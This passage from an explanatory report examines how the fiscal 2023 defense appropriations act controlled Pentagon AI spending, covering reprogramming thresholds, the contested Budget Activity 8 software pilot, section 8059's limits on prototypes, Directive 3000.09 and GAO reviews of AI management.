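The authorization act can also impose duties by statute. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* reproduces section 846 of the fiscal 2023 authorization, which requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to report on software delivery times in consultation with the CDAO and the chief information officer. The first report was due within a year of enactment, by 23 December 2023, and further reports are due annually until the end of 2028. Later statements by the appropriators do not change this duty.

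### How far the Pentagon could move AI money

Congress expects the Pentagon to move some money during the year, because officials plan each budget long before they spend it. The Pentagon can make small moves within an account without permission, but it needs the committees' prior approval for larger ones. For research lines, the threshold is $10 million or 20% of the line, whichever is less.

The Army's applied research line for AI received $16.454 million. Twenty percent of that is about $3.3 million, which is less than $10 million, so the lower figure is the threshold. The threshold is about $2.1 million for the Army's basic research line for AI and about $1.3 million for its advanced technology line. The $10 million figure applies only to lines above $50 million, and all three are well below that.

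The threshold is cumulative. If the Army took $2 million from the applied research line in the spring and another $2 million in the summer, the second move would need approval even though each is below $3.3 million. The same limit applies to money moving in, so the Army could not double its AI research line without approval, even if it found spare money elsewhere in its research account.

Program increases have a stricter rule. The Pentagon must track each one as a special interest item at the stated amount, and officials may not use small moves of money to reduce it or to restore funding that Congress cut. The Army could not take even $1 million from the $15 million increase for "pragmatic AI" without prior approval. The rules on named purpose and competitive award also applied.

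Section 8007 of the act required the Pentagon to record the starting amounts in a baseline report within 60 days, by 27 February 2023. That report is the right document for checking later movements because it shows each line after Congress's changes. The published request gives the wrong starting point for any line that Congress altered.

These controls are good at stopping the Pentagon from spending AI money on something else, but much less useful for judging the quality of the work. A contractor could receive the full amount through a fair competition, do exactly what the label describes, and still produce a tool that soldiers don't use.

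### The software pilot

The sharpest dispute over digital spending in the 2023 act was about which type of appropriation should pay for software. Since fiscal 2021, Congress had let a few programs, with Project Maven's budget line among the first, pay for software development, purchase and upkeep from a single research category, Budget Activity 8, instead of three separate accounts.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Software teams release new versions constantly, and the same engineers may fix a bug and add a feature on the same day. Under the ordinary rules, the fix may count as maintenance and the feature as development. Towell and Keys note that the Pentagon develops each budget request over a two-year cycle, so a manager has to guess far in advance how that work will divide. If the guess is wrong, the program may have money it cannot legally spend on the work at hand.

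AI makes the categories even harder to apply. A team that retrains an image-recognition model on new photographs may be keeping an existing tool accurate or training it to recognize a new kind of vehicle. The code and staff may be the same in both cases.

For fiscal 2023 the Pentagon asked to add ten programs to the pilot, but Congress refused. The negotiators explained that the Pentagon had been late with its required reports and had not supplied the performance data needed to judge the programs already in the pilot. They moved the money for the ten programs back to the older accounts rather than cancel the work. The Air Force's operation and maintenance table alone shows roughly $450 million of these transfers.

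The committees also had a reasonable case. With separate accounts, Congress can see whether it is paying to develop, buy or maintain something, and can more easily spot a program that never leaves development. Congress had agreed to a trial, which was meant to produce evidence. Without figures on how quickly the pilot programs delivered working software, preferably compared with similar programs under the ordinary rules, there was little basis for more than doubling the number of participants.

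The committees had the better argument about the expansion, although their evidence did not show that the pilot had failed. Late paperwork is weak evidence of whether software reached its users faster. The refusal also burdened programs that had planned around a single flexible fund. They had to divide their work again and spend part of the money sooner, because operation and maintenance money expires a year sooner than research money.

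The transfers also distort comparisons between accounts. Towell and Keys list six categories that the Pentagon's financial rules use for congressional changes, with "directed transfers" between accounts separate from cuts and additions. A reader who sees only the research table could mistake a transfer for a cut, and one who sees only the operation and maintenance table could mistake it for a large increase in software funding.

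The pilot continued, with Budget Activity 8 still in the Pentagon's research requests for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. In March 2024, a commission that Congress had created to study Pentagon budgeting recommended letting any of the three kinds of money pay for the whole life of a software product. That would make the pilot's exception the general rule for software.

The committees' objection also applies to that proposal. The yearly delivery-time reports under section 846 could supply some of the missing evidence if readers can use them to compare pilot programs with others. An average for the whole department would be much less useful, because the pilot programs are a small and unusual group.

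### Prototypes that looked like finished equipment

Appropriators had a related worry that the Pentagon could use research money to acquire a fleet without asking for procurement money. The Pentagon can use research money to build the prototypes it needs for testing, but if it builds enough of them and gives them to operational units, it has in effect bought a fleet. Congress then loses the chance to examine the number of units, the price of each and the cost of upkeep, as it would for a procurement request.

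Section 8059 of the act bars the use of research money for finished items meant for operational use, training or inventory, but exempts items used in development, prototyping and testing. The 2023 version narrows the prototyping exception to work that follows an approved test strategy. The Secretary of Defense can waive the restriction case by case by certifying to the appropriators that doing so is in the interest of national security.

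The change matters for autonomous systems, although the section applies to all kinds of equipment. Suppose a service buys thirty small unmanned boats. Five might be enough to test whether the navigation software works. The other twenty-five could be for a larger trial of how the boats operate together, or they could be a first operational squadron labeled as prototypes. Officials and Congress can't tell which from the number alone, but they can check the purchase against a written test strategy.

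The section requires the service to plan what it will test, which is a modest demand for a vehicle that steers itself, and it does not forbid trials with operational units. A fair objection to the stricter wording is that a rigid line between testing and use could slow crews' learning, since they often learn how to use an autonomous vehicle only by taking it on real operations.

### Testing, human control and command networks

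The amended section 8059 and the $1.1 billion for test infrastructure both deal with testing, but neither sets a safety standard that an AI system must meet. Testers can use better ranges to find out how a system fails, but the ranges do not determine how much failure is acceptable.

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an executive policy rather than an appropriations provision, so the department can change it without asking Congress. It issued a revised version on 25 January 2023, less than a month after Biden signed the act. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

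Passages in the House report and the final statement, particularly those on joint command and control, can affect AI even when their titles do not mention it. Anyone searching for instructions should therefore include the terms "autonomous", "data", "command and control" and "software", and record the verb, the responsible official and the deadline for each result.

### Looking for results

The Pentagon's later budget justification books are the best public source on what happened to a program increase. Each year's books describe work done two years earlier, so those for fiscal 2025, from March 2024, cover what programs did with their 2023 money. They use the phrase "Congressional Add", which Towell and Keys give as the official name for upward adjustments. The entries usually give an amount and a few lines about the work. They can show that an Army AI project received its money and bought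 a particular study or tool, but programs write the entries themselves and rarely state whether anyone adopted the result.

Congress can also take money back through a rescission, which Towell and Keys describe as a cut to money from an earlier year that is still available and that the Pentagon has not yet committed. Biden signed the next defense funding act in March 2024, six months before the 2023 research money expired, so that act could have cancelled some of it. An increase in the 2023 table therefore does not prove that a program kept the money.

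Reports are harder to trace because most go directly to the committees, which often do not publish them. If there is no public copy of the cyber organization chart due in March 2023, for example, the Pentagon may still have delivered it on time. The committees' complaint about the software pilot is unusually useful because it publicly documented that reports were missing.

The Government Accountability Office offers a more independent view, though its reviews examine how the Pentagon manages AI and do not track individual items from the 2023 tables. In *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023), it found that the Pentagon had not issued department-wide guidance for buying AI. Congress had thus added money for AI projects across many offices before those offices had common guidance. The Pentagon agreed with the office's recommendations.

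A second review, *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023), found that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce or identified who was in it. That makes the act's $50 million for digital talent hard to assess. Officials could count courses or new hires, but without a definition they could not say what share of the AI workforce the money had reached or whether that workforce had grown.

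The record on joint command and control is similar. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Further Progress Hinges on Establishing a Comprehensive Framework* (2025) that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide its investments and measure progress toward its goals. More than two years after the 2023 act, Congress therefore still could not easily tell how far its money had advanced the effort. The finding concerns the measurement of progress, so some individual tools may still have worked well.

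### Later acts and the CDAO

Congress later interrupted the detailed control that appropriators had used in 2022. It passed a full defense act for fiscal 2024 but funded the Pentagon for all of fiscal 2025 through a stopgap law, which President Trump signed in March 2025. That law had no explanatory statement and no new public project tables or instructions like those of 2023, and the Pentagon had more freedom to divide money within accounts. Congress returned to a full act with a statement for fiscal 2026.

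A program increase also lasts only as long as its appropriation. If Congress adds $12.5 million for countering hostile AI in one year, the Pentagon may leave it out of the next request, and Congress then has to add it again. The Senate's July 2022 draft was meant to end that cycle for AI at the combatant commands. If a project appears in later requests, the Pentagon has come to support it, which is better evidence of lasting change than another congressional increase.

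Martell left the CDAO in 2024, and Radha Plumb succeeded him. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary since its creation. The move could bring the CDAO closer to the Pentagon's laboratories and prototype programs, but it could also weaken its influence with the services because its requests now come from one level lower.
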